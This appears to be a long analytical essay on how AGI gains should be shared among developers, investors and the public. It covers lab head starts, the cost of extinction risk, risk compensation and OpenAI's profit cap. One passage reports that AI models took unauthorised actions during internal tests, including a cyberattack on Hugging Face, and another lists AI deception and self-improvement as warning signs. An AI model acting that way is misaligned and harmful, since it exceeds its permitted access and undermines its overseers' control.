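Open-weight models are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a level that a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, with an average of seven. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

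These gaps do not show how long the world would have waited if the leader had never existed. Followers learn from leaders, even if only that a method works and that customers will pay for the result. Thomas Hancock apparently began developing vulcanised rubber only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's, and might have taken far longer without it. Public tests can also understate a lead because they leave out unreleased models. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, both companies have much stronger models than those they have released.

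Because of its early work, a leading laboratory may bring AGI forward by more than its final lead over its rivals. Suppose AGI needs six discoveries, one after another, and the same laboratory makes and publishes each one two months before anyone else would have. It has brought AGI forward by a year, even though its rivals are never more than two months behind.

Other considerations shorten the delay. If Anthropic had never existed, its founders, who came from OpenAI, might have done much of the same work there. Other companies would also have wanted much of the computing power that Anthropic has committed to buying. There are many potential buyers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading laboratories in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China.

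### What a head start is worth

Suppose AGI produces a surplus of S = $10 trillion a year forever, and we discount future benefits at a rate of r = 5 per cent a year. On the day AGI arrives, the whole surplus is worth V = S/r = $200 trillion. If it arrives T years later, its value as seen from the original date is only V × e^(−rT). A developer who prevents that delay therefore adds

V × (1 − e^(−rT)).

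| Delay without the developer | Value added | Share of the $200 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | $1.3 trillion | 0.7% |
| 93 days | $2.5 trillion | 1.3% |
| Six months | $4.9 trillion | 2.5% |
| One year | $9.8 trillion | 4.9% |
| Three years | $27.9 trillion | 13.9% |
| Ten years | $78.7 trillion | 39.3% |
| Nobody else ever succeeds | $200 trillion | 100% |

Having AGI a year earlier is worth roughly one year's surplus, so the discount rate has little effect on the dollar amount. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the extra year is worth $9.9 trillion, but that is only 2 per cent of the surplus's total value, which is larger at lower discount rates.

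Growth in the surplus matters more. If the surplus grows by 3 per cent a year, the total is worth $10 trillion/(0.05 − 0.03) = $500 trillion. If the growth starts only when AGI arrives, a year's delay leaves the world a year behind forever, and preventing it is worth $24.4 trillion, which is still 4.9 per cent of the total. But the world might catch up, for example if other people built the chips and power stations in the meantime. The delay would then cost only the first year's surplus, $9.9 trillion, or 2 per cent of the total.

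The estimate depends most on the chance that nobody else would have succeeded. If a replacement has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the first developer adds 32 per cent of the $200 trillion on average. If that chance is 2.5 per cent, the developer adds 66 per cent. Even a small chance of a very long wait can account for most of the expected contribution. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that a rival was six months behind and a 5 per cent chance that nobody else would ever have built AGI. The expected contribution is then 7.3 per cent of the $200 trillion, and about two thirds of it comes from the second possibility.

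These results make Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent look less like a bargain. In this example, 2.2 per cent is $4.4 trillion, the entire value a developer adds by being a little over five months ahead. A reward of that size would leave nothing for the writers, scientists and chipmakers who also made the early arrival possible. Boudreaux's comparison works only if society would have gone without the $100 of benefit if the innovator had not provided it.

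But a small share of $200 trillion is still a lot of money. A 93-day head start is worth more than all of Anthropic, at either Parekh's late-November value of about $1.2 trillion or the $2.2 trillion implied by December's share price and the larger share count. One day is worth about $27 billion, so a founder with a $29 billion stake would have added that much by bringing AGI forward about 25 hours. It would be hard to show that one person, rather than the engineers or the chips, was responsible for those hours. The calculation also assumes a surplus that does not exist yet and leaves out whether arriving sooner makes AGI more dangerous. Still, even if someone else would have built AGI a few months later, that does not show that today's fortunes are too large.

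### When everyone is replaceable

Suppose five laboratories are within weeks of building AGI. Without any one of them, the surplus would arrive almost on time, so each makes almost no difference. Without all five, it might arrive ten years later, at a cost of $79 trillion. If people deserve rewards only for the difference they make individually, nobody deserves any of that $79 trillion, although the five laboratories produced it together. (The Shapley value avoids this result, and gave each of two interchangeable laboratories a sixth.)

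In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hundred trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and single-handedly save ten other people, and a fifth person is ready to take over at the platform. Parfit argued that this rescuer should go, because the miners will survive either way and going saves ten more lives.

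Parfit's example is a good argument for considering what difference an action would make when deciding what to do, but it is less convincing as a guide to who deserves credit afterwards. If there had been nobody else to save and the original four had rescued the miners, few people would say that the four deserved no thanks because a fifth person was ready to help. People seem to deserve some credit for what they actually did, so a laboratory does not lose its whole claim because a rival was close behind.

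Developers can use this reply, but it doesn't justify a particular sum of money. Each rescuer deserves thanks, but they cannot each take credit for saving a hundred lives. And if the reward is for the work itself, a laboratory that finishes two months later has done nearly the same work and deserves nearly the same reward. To defend a very large reward, developers usually point to how much value they added, which depends on what would have happened without them.

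Merton offers another reason to give replaceable people credit. He argued that when several teams work on the same problem, the duplication can be useful because it makes it more likely that somebody succeeds. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 40 per cent chance of building AGI, and nobody else will ever try. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92 per cent with all five and 87 per cent with four. Each laboratory therefore adds 5.2 percentage points, worth about $10.4 trillion. That is more than the value of a one-year head start, and by this measure the laboratories that fail deserve as much as those that succeed.

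The public's claim depends on counting writers as a group, so critics should count developers as a group too. The developers' combined contribution could then be large, but its size depends on which developers are included. If the five leading laboratories had never existed, universities or smaller companies might have taken their place within three years instead of ten, which would reduce the $79 trillion to $28 trillion.

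### Luck in being first

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Bell won the resulting legal dispute three years later. When two inventors are that close, an illness or a delayed train can decide which of them gets the patent.

Scientists who make the same discovery at about the same time often share the credit. Michaël Bikard, who studies simultaneous discoveries, explains in INSEAD Knowledge that journals sometimes print two teams' papers side by side, but that technological invention has no similar custom. Clancy cites evidence that structural biologists who lose a race to publish usually still publish their results, and receive only about 20 per cent fewer citations than the winners.

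An inventor can also be too early. Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea similar to the transistor in 1926, but he almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time. Bell Labs filed its patent in 1948, when better materials were available. The founders of today's AI companies were also lucky in their timing, because they started when chips were fast, the web was full of text and Google had already published the Transformer. An equally talented group with the same plan in 1995 would have failed.

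So far, close rivals in AI have earned similar amounts. Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Luck would matter much more if the first company to build AGI gained a lasting advantage. Two laboratories could then do equally good work and finish a month apart, and one could end up with trillions of dollars while the other went bankrupt. Both would deserve something for their work, but the difference between their rewards would be mostly due to luck.

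## Counting the risks taken and the risks imposed

Investors who had no part in building a model often defend their gains by saying they could have lost everything. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) cites an April 2024 memo in which the venture firm Bessemer wrote that it might lose some or all of its money if Anthropic missed its targets. Bessemer's stake was worth about $10 billion at the listing price. The danger was real, since as late as the third quarter of 2025 Anthropic earned only 68 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing power, though a year later it earned $1.72.

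The public also faced a danger, but had no stake in the company and no say in whether to take the risk. A full account of what developers and investors deserve has to include both the risks they took and the risks they imposed on others.

### The fair price of a bet

Suppose an investor puts $1 million into a company that has a 1-in-50 chance of success and will be worthless if it fails. The investor breaks even on average if success pays $50 million. If the same money could have earned a return of r a year elsewhere for n years, and the chance of success is p, the investor needs to multiply the money by

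R = (1 + r)^n / p.

Over five years, that is 64-fold if the alternative pays 5 per cent a year and 124-fold if it pays 20 per cent.

People who dislike risk will want more, but how much more depends on the share of their wealth they stake. Suppose every doubling of someone's wealth improves their life by the same amount. Ignoring interest, a person who stakes a tenth of their wealth on the 1-in-50 bet needs a return of about 1,740 times the stake to make it worthwhile, while a person who stakes a thousandth needs only 51 times.

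Most of the money in venture funds is closer to the second case. Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, which held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock at the listing price, told CNBC that his job is "to get dollars back into foundations and endowments", and such clients spread their money over many investments. Founders often risk more of what they have, but Anthropic's founders could have found well-paid work if the company had failed. By Quiroz-Gutierrez's account, each sold about $280 million of shares in the listing, so they would still be rich if their remaining shares became worthless.

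Some early investors made far more than 50 times their money. The first funding round valued Anthropic at $1 billion, according to Wei Dai, a cryptographer who turned down an invitation to invest in it. The listing valued the company at 1,500 times as much, but it had issued many new shares by then, which reduced the fraction early investors owned. If their fraction fell by three quarters, they made 375 times their money.

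Even a 1,520-fold return does not prove that the bet was too generous. Suppose an investment has a 1-in-50 chance of success and returns nothing if it fails. If 49 out of every 50 successes return 20 times the investment and one returns 1,520 times, the average success returns 50 times, so investors only break even on average.

But suppose the average success returned 500 times the money. Then every dollar invested had an expected return of $10, and the risk cannot explain the other $9. The investor may have seen promise that others had missed, which would count as a contribution, or may have known the founders and been invited to invest, in which case much of the $9 is economic rent.

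### Losers who took the same risk

Suppose fifty investors each put $1 million into a different company, all with the same 1-in-50 odds, and one of them gets $50 million. All fifty took the same risk, so risk cannot make the winner more deserving than the losers. If people deserve rewards for bearing risk, all fifty deserve the same reward, and they should split the $50 million evenly, at $1 million each.

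The winner still has a good claim to the $50 million, because everyone agreed to the terms beforehand. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called luck in a gamble that someone chose to take *option luck*, and thought people could fairly keep what they won from it if others had the same chance to gamble. Most people did not have that chance with Anthropic, because its shares were not on a stock exchange until November 2026 and its early funding rounds were open only to people it invited. A nurse who would gladly have risked $1,000 in 2021 missed out because nobody offered her the bet.

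Shareholders also do not bear all the losses, because under limited liability they can lose what they put in but do not have to pay the company's debts. Suppose shareholders supply $10 million, the company borrows $90 million, and it spends the whole $100 million on a project with a 40 per cent chance of returning $200 million and a 60 per cent chance of returning nothing. The project loses $20 million on average. Leaving interest aside, the shareholders have a 40 per cent chance of keeping $110 million, so they receive an average of $44 million, more than four times what they put in. The lenders get back an average of only $36 million of their $90 million.

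Lenders who understood these odds would refuse to lend unless they expected a government to rescue them, in which case taxpayers would bear the loss with no chance of the gain. In AI, much of this risk lies with suppliers. If Anthropic could not pay for the computing power it has promised to buy, cloud companies and their lenders would be left with unneeded data centres.

Limited liability protects shareholders from claims by lenders, suppliers and people outside the deal. Of these, only lenders and suppliers can charge for the risk they take.

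### Risks to people who never agreed

A *risk externality* is a danger that an activity imposes on people who did not agree to it and are not paid for it. AI companies have already imposed some. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the outside world during internal tests, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. The most serious danger is that people lose control of a much more capable system and it kills everyone.

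In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a *common good principle*, under which AI that far surpasses human abilities should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on collaboration, adds a practical reason to start collaborating early: nobody yet knows who will benefit most from it. The principle later helped inspire the Windfall Clause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*. Bostrom's principle rules out developing such AI for a few owners alone, but it does not specify how large a share the owners may keep.

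Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds superintelligence, she shares the danger, so they argue that fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if it goes well. They extend this to a Risk Compensation Principle, under which governments should consider arranging compensation for people on whom others impose risks. It applies especially when nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, because they would be dead or the company responsible could not afford it.

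Under this argument, everyone alive during the dangerous period has a claim, which avoids the collective inheritance argument's difficulty in identifying the heirs. A Kenyan programmer, a farmer in Malawi and an American who has never written anything online would all die in the same disaster. Their claims don't depend on who wrote the training data or whether dead scientists can have heirs.

### What one percentage point costs

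Suppose the developers of AGI add one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 80 million deaths. At $1 million per life, the cost is $80 trillion, roughly two thirds of *gross world product*, the total yearly output of the world economy.

The calculation treats every life as equally valuable and leaves out future generations. US government agencies use values of more than $10 million per life, which would make the cost over $800 trillion. A value based on what people in poor countries can afford to pay for safety would make it much lower. The percentage point is only the risk the developers add, compared with a world in which they had done something else.

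| Added chance that everyone dies | Average deaths | Total cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $0.8 trillion | $100 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | $8 trillion | $1,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | $80 trillion | $10,000 |
| 2.5 percentage points | 200 million | $200 trillion | $25,000 |
| 10 percentage points | 800 million | $800 trillion | $100,000 |

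If the surplus from AGI is worth $200 trillion, as in the earlier example, an added risk of 2.5 percentage points costs as much as the whole surplus. Anthropic's market value of $2.2 trillion would cover the cost of an added risk of less than 0.03 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,600.

A much larger surplus would change the comparison. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that cheap human-level AI could multiply world output by several orders of magnitude within a few years. A surplus of $1,000 trillion a year would cover an $80 trillion payment in about a month.

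### How large insiders think the danger is

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he also said this danger did not come from present models.

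Other well-known estimates are similar. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of 25 per cent was for AI going very badly, which could include outcomes short of extinction. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5 per cent for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI.

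Nobody can check these numbers against past cases. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, counts moderate probabilities of mass extinction among the most extreme views of the risk. People who work for AI companies may exaggerate the danger because it makes their work seem important, or play it down because they own shares. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear privately.

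The estimates also cover the total danger from AI. Hubinger's 10 per cent does not mean that Anthropic adds ten percentage points, because other companies might create much of that danger without Anthropic. But his statement makes it hard for his colleagues to claim they didn't know about the risk. A company whose senior staff think AI may kill everyone is imposing that risk knowingly, even if the risk turns out to have been small.

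### Wei Dai and Nick Bostrom

In 2025 Bostrom proposed that AGI companies remain ordinary corporations and let people and governments around the world buy their shares. Dai objected that this would legitimise huge gains for the founders and early investors. He had refused to invest in Anthropic's first round because he did not want to add to the danger from AI or to signal that another AI laboratory was a good idea. He argued that the people who started and funded these companies had left the world worse off by raising the risk of catastrophe, and that rewarding them would be unfair and create bad incentives.

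Bostrom asked whether AI needs a different standard from the rest of the economy, where financial rewards have little to do with whether someone raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. He suggested that because people invested their time and money under the existing rules, there should be a presumption against confiscating the proceeds afterwards. Anyone who thinks these people did harm could give them less moral praise instead. He added that his proposal allowed for higher taxes on enormous gains, as long as the rates did not approach 100 per cent.

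Dai and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to. Dai's main point is about what people deserve, and Bostrom answers by appealing to their legitimate expectations. Both could be right about the shares that exist now, because people can be entitled to money they earned by doing harm. Bostrom's answer, like other appeals to legitimate expectations, is weaker for shares that nobody has issued yet.

His earlier paper with Dafoe and Flynn also supports Dai's argument. It describes risk externalities as a problem that policymakers often overlook outside AI too, and offers its Risk Compensation Principle as a general rule. Many governments already tax tobacco, and some charge companies for pollution. So Dai can apply the same standard to the much larger danger from AI.

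Dai also makes a strong point about incentives. A dollar invested in that first round would now be worth hundreds, even after dilution, and Dai gave up that gain to avoid doing harm. Someone who thought the danger was just as serious but invested anyway would have become rich. If the next generation of investors expects the same treatment, the careful ones will stay out and less careful investors will own the companies.

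Others in the discussion questioned whether one investor matters. One argued that Dai could have invested and publicly stated his concerns, since the founders would have found the money elsewhere. Another answered that early money is much harder to replace, and that support from people known for worrying about safety helped Anthropic recruit its first researchers. Investors who argue that their money was replaceable also weaken their own claim to a reward, because it would mean they contributed very little to the company's success.

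### Worse rivals and earlier cures

Developers can reply that they reduced the danger by keeping worse companies out of the lead. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff reason this way, believing that no rival would act as responsibly and that they therefore have the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls this a trap, where nobody thinks they can stop alone because that would give the lead to whoever worries least.

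Suppose the reply is true, and the chance of extinction is 8 per cent if a careful laboratory leads and 12 per cent if a careless one does. By leading, the careful laboratory reduces the risk by four percentage points, which is worth $320 trillion at the same price per life. But suppose the careless laboratory would have moved slowly without a competitor, with a risk of 6 per cent. The careful laboratory has then added two percentage points of risk by starting a race, at a cost of $160 trillion. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a race can increase risk in this way, because developers have less time for safety research and are less willing to accept delays for testing.

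Either amount is much larger than anything in the earlier calculations about training data or head starts. Whether a developer's contribution is positive or negative therefore depends mostly on whether it made the world safer, which nobody can measure. The developers are also poor judges of it. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal statement that companies keep building because of commercial pressure as well as fear of "less responsible" competitors, and both motives lead to the same decisions. Outsiders also disagree with Anthropic's view of itself. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety about the risks the company is taking, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

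Developers might also save lives by bringing cures sooner. Bostrom and colleagues point out that whether AI arrives in time to save them may matter a great deal to people who care a lot about their own or their family's survival. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI arrived a year earlier and prevented a tenth of a year's deaths, it would save 6 million lives, which equals the expected deaths from 0.075 percentage points of extinction risk. A year's head start is also worth about $9.8 trillion in surplus, equivalent to another 0.12 points of risk. Under these assumptions, a developer who brings AGI forward by a year does more good than harm only if it adds less than about 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk.

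Even if AGI prevented every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths, equivalent to a 0.75 percentage point increase in the risk of everyone dying. The argument from cures is therefore strong for people who think that avoiding the delay adds only a tiny risk, but weak for anyone who thinks it adds a tenth of the total risk Hubinger sees from AI.

### Whether risk cancels desert or creates a debt

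On the contribution principle, people who have done more harm than good deserve no reward, however hard they worked. If Dai is right about the founders, they deserve none. But we have to judge each person separately. A researcher who made models safer may deserve a lot even if the company as a whole made the world more dangerous, while an investor who only supplied money for faster training may deserve nothing. Showing that someone deserves no reward also doesn't settle who should get the money instead.

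A person can deserve a reward and owe a debt at the same time. A builder who puts up an excellent hospital should be paid for it, and should also pay for the neighbour's wall that the crane knocked down. Similarly, a developer could owe each person $10,000 for adding one percentage point of risk and still have a claim to part of what is left.

Developers can owe people money for exposing them to the risk of a disaster, even if it never happens. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger has wronged the stranger even if the gun does not fire. The same applies to the girl in Azerbaijan, even if AGI goes well and she ends up alive and perhaps much richer. If AGI goes badly, nobody will be left to collect, so the developers must pay either in advance or in the cases where everyone survives. With a 10 per cent risk that everyone dies, a payment that people receive only if they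 survive has to be about 11 per cent larger than one made in advance to have the same value on average.

Developers could answer that they have already compensated people with cheap medicine and other services, which might well be worth $10,000 to each person. Bostrom and colleagues also warn against charging companies for the harm they might do without crediting them for the good they do for others. Suppose a project would bring its owner $20 million and other people $100 million, while imposing a risk that costs $30 million. If the owner has to pay the $30 million and gets nothing for the $100 million, the project stops and the world loses a net benefit of $90 million. But even if an AI company benefits people on average, this girl may not have received any of that benefit.

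Hanson has proposed a way to charge for the danger without estimating the chance of extinction. An AI company would pay damages of

D = (M + H) × F^N

whenever its system caused harm. H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, F is a number greater than 1, and N counts how many of eight warning signs played a part, such as the AI deceiving people, improving itself or stealing property. If a system did $10 million of damage with four warning signs, and lawmakers had set M at $1 million and F at 3, the company would owe $891 million. This makes small accidents very expensive if they resemble the beginning of a large one. It would not pay the girl in Azerbaijan anything unless an accident harmed her.

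Equal exposure to risk supports equal compensation, but not necessarily an equal division of the whole surplus. If the surplus is worth $200 trillion and developers added one percentage point of risk, $80 trillion should be divided equally among everyone, and the other $120 trillion is still open to claims based on contribution. At 2.5 percentage points, compensation would use up the whole surplus. So anyone who argues from risk alone that the whole surplus should be divided equally must believe either that the risk is large compared with the surplus or that money cannot make up for a risk people had no chance to refuse. The second belief is a better reason to stop the developers than to accept a share of the profits.

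Bostrom and colleagues also give an argument for sharing that does not depend on anyone being in danger. As long as nobody knows who will create advanced AI, most people would benefit from agreeing to share the gains, because an extra dollar matters much less to someone who is already rich. The agreement works like insurance, which people have to buy before they know whether they will need it. In 2014 almost anyone might have accepted such a deal, but the founders of Anthropic, with $29 billion each, now have much less reason to.

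## Limiting investors' returns: OpenAI's profit cap

Building AGI takes enormous amounts of money, and investors will supply it only if they expect to gain. This incentive argument justifies only the return needed to attract them, and anything more is economic rent. A *capped-profit company* contractually limits its investors' returns to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any profit beyond that goes elsewhere. OpenAI set up the best-known one in 2019 and removed the cap in 2025.

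### Choosing the multiple

Suppose a fund would invest $10 million in an AI company for the prospect of 20 times its money, and the company offers up to 100 times. If everything goes well, the fund collects $1 billion, and $800 million of that is rent. The company cannot observe the lowest offer the fund would take, and the fund has good reason to exaggerate it. But if investors put money in with a cap of 100 times, the company learns that 100 was enough and that a higher cap would only have added rent.

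A cap can also deter investors who think they are unlikely to reach it. In an earlier example, a bet with a 1-in-50 chance of success broke even only because one success in 50 returned 1,520 times the money, while the others returned 20 times. Capping returns at 100 times the money would cut the average success from 50 times to about 22, so the investor would get back, on average, 43 cents for each dollar invested. To attract that investor, the company would have to offer a bigger share of its ordinary successes.

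A cap that attracts enough capital could still be lower or higher than what investors deserve. Suppose the fund's $10 million brought AGI forward by one day, which was worth about $27 billion in the earlier example of a $10 trillion yearly surplus. The contribution principle then makes a limit of $1 billion look too low, provided the fund deserves credit for what its money did. If the fund deserves only a return for waiting, the limit is more than 350 times too high, since five years at 5 per cent comes to $2.8 million.

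### Cohen's objection to incentives

The philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked incentive arguments in his 1991 Tanner Lectures and again in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). He was responding to Britain's 1988 budget, which cut the top income tax rate from 60 to 40 per cent. Its defenders said that talented people would work harder if they kept more of their pay, and that the poor would benefit.

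Cohen compared this to a kidnapper arguing that children should be with their parents, that he will not return this child unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. That may be good advice for the parents, but the kidnapper cannot use it to justify himself, because he makes the second premise true. Similarly, an investor who says "nobody would fund AGI for less" is partly describing a choice investors make.

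Cohen objected to people who could do the work for ordinary pay, refuse to, and then call the resulting inequality necessary. He accepted extra pay as compensation for unusually unpleasant work, and he allowed people some room to pursue their own interests.

Investors have some good replies. Unlike parents, who have a right to their child, OpenAI had no right to anyone's $10 million. Many fund managers also invest other people's savings, and it would be wrong for them to give up those people's returns for the good of humanity without asking. Followers of Rawls add that justice applies mainly to a society's institutions, so people may bargain for what they can get under fair rules.

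These replies work less well for people who say they are building AGI for everyone's benefit. In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were discussing whether to add a for-profit company to their nonprofit, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in his private files, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The note appears in a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). It does not show that Brockman would have left if offered less. But if a founder did insist on $1 billion to pursue a charitable mission, Cohen would say the payment was necessary only because the founder demanded it.

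A nonprofit that needs billions of dollars may have to pay what investors ask, just as parents may have to pay a kidnapper's ransom. But if Cohen is right, the returns allowed under the cap are what OpenAI had to pay to raise the money, and the incentive argument doesn't show that investors are morally entitled to them.

### Who was to be paid first

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2017 its founders thought AGI would take more money than they could raise in donations, and, as Fortune (2025) explains, Microsoft and other backers wanted a financial return. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Its money was to go out in this order:

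1. The company paid its costs and could reinvest as much as it liked.
2. Investors and employees received returns up to limits that each had negotiated in advance.
3. The nonprofit received everything else.

OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, a limit it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us". It expected lower limits in later rounds. Suppose one of those first investors put in $10 million, making its cap $1 billion. If its stake would have paid $3 billion without the cap, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $2 billion. If the stake would have paid $900 million, the investor keeps all of it. In general, if an investor puts in I with a limit of m times, and its stake would have paid P without the cap, the investor receives the smaller of P and m × I, and the nonprofit receives the rest.

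OpenAI tried to keep these payments from influencing its decisions. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions, including payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed documents accepting that the mission came first. The cover of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a company that held stakes in OpenAI, warned investors that OpenAI might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so.

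The limits did fall as the company grew. The ruling in Musk's case gives the terms of Microsoft's three main investments:

| Year | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| **Total** | **$13 billion** | **$92 billion** | **7.1** |

This is roughly what the incentive argument recommends, because a less risky investment needs a smaller potential return. Ignoring interest, an investment that returns 20 times the money breaks even on average if it has a 5 per cent chance of success, while one that returns six times needs about a 17 per cent chance. The early investments were risky. According to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, Bill Gates warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2019, "You're going to burn this billion dollars."

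The nonprofit also had a capped claim. It had transferred nearly all its intellectual property and all its employees to the new company. The 2023 agreement valued the intellectual property at $60.8 million and capped the nonprofit's return at 100 times that, or $6.08 billion. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that all the capped claims together came to $275 billion. The nonprofit would therefore get about 2 per cent of the first $275 billion, and Microsoft would get a third. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really fifteen times as important as the nonprofit's.

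It is a fair challenge to the $60.8 million valuation, because Microsoft wanted to invest in that property and the people who made it. But the comparison leaves out the nonprofit's claim to everything after the first $275 billion. If OpenAI had paid out $10 trillion under those limits, the nonprofit would have received more than 97 per cent of it.

### A cap that rose by a fifth each year

OpenAI's 2019 announcement did not mention that the cap might rise. In 2023 The Economist and The Information reported that the cap would increase by 20 per cent a year from 2025. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post that collects the evidence, noted that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change.

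The ruling confirms the rule for at least part of Microsoft's money. The $60 billion limit on its 2023 investment was to rise by 20 per cent a year starting in January 2025. Trial testimony suggests that the increase applied to the whole $92 billion. It is less clear that it also covered the first investors, whose limit was 100 times their money. If it did, the limit after t yearly increases would be

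100 × 1.2^t.

The cap would reach about 250 times the original investment after five increases, 620 times after ten and 3,800 times after twenty. Microsoft's $92 billion cap would rise to about $570 billion after ten increases, or to $404 billion if only the $60 billion part rose.

There is a reasonable case for some increase, because a fixed limit is worth less the longer investors wait, which gives them a motive to demand profits quickly even if a slower approach would be safer. A limit that rises with ordinary interest removes that motive. But 20 per cent a year is far above ordinary interest, and the increases reduced the nonprofit's share. If all $275 billion of capped claims had grown at this rate, with nobody paid in the meantime, they would have reached $1 trillion in about seven years and $10 trillion in about twenty. The nonprofit would have received most of the wealth only if OpenAI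 became hugely profitable fairly soon.

The incentive argument can support raising the cap for Microsoft's 2023 investment, because Microsoft knew about the increase when it decided to invest. People who invested in 2019 had already done so on the original terms, so the argument doesn't support raising the cap for them.

### How OpenAI removed the cap

In 2024 OpenAI planned to separate the company from the nonprofit, which would have received a large block of shares in exchange for giving up control. Investors pressed OpenAI to restructure and lift the cap, and half of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on its doing so. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reports that investors in two funding rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion in total if OpenAI missed its deadlines.

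The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have blocked the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, but it would still remove the caps on profits. Altman wrote in a letter to employees that the old structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many AGI companies.

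Obsolete replied that if OpenAI no longer expected trillions in profit, the caps would hardly matter, and investors would not be trying so hard to remove them. That is persuasive for the first investors, whose returns were capped at 100 times their investment. Later investors could reach their caps much sooner. Someone who invested at a $300 billion valuation with a cap of six times would reach it at $1.8 trillion, and OpenAI was already valued at about $1.25 trillion in its latest reported round. So Altman could be right that no company will dominate, and investors would still have had good reason to dislike the caps. But in that case, his argument is no reason for the nonprofit to give up its claim cheaply.

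California's attorney general signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and the company completed its recapitalisation the next day. The for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26 per cent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and employees, former employees and other investors received the remaining 47 per cent. All of them hold ordinary stock with no limit on its returns.

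Under the change, Microsoft also gave up its place among the first in line for payment. If OpenAI's total payout had been small, Microsoft would have done better with its old $92 billion claim. But 27 per cent of the total is worth more than $92 billion once the total passes about $341 billion, and OpenAI was already worth $500 billion. At a total of $10 trillion, Microsoft would get $2.7 trillion, while its old claim would have paid $92 billion, or roughly $570 billion after ten yearly increases.

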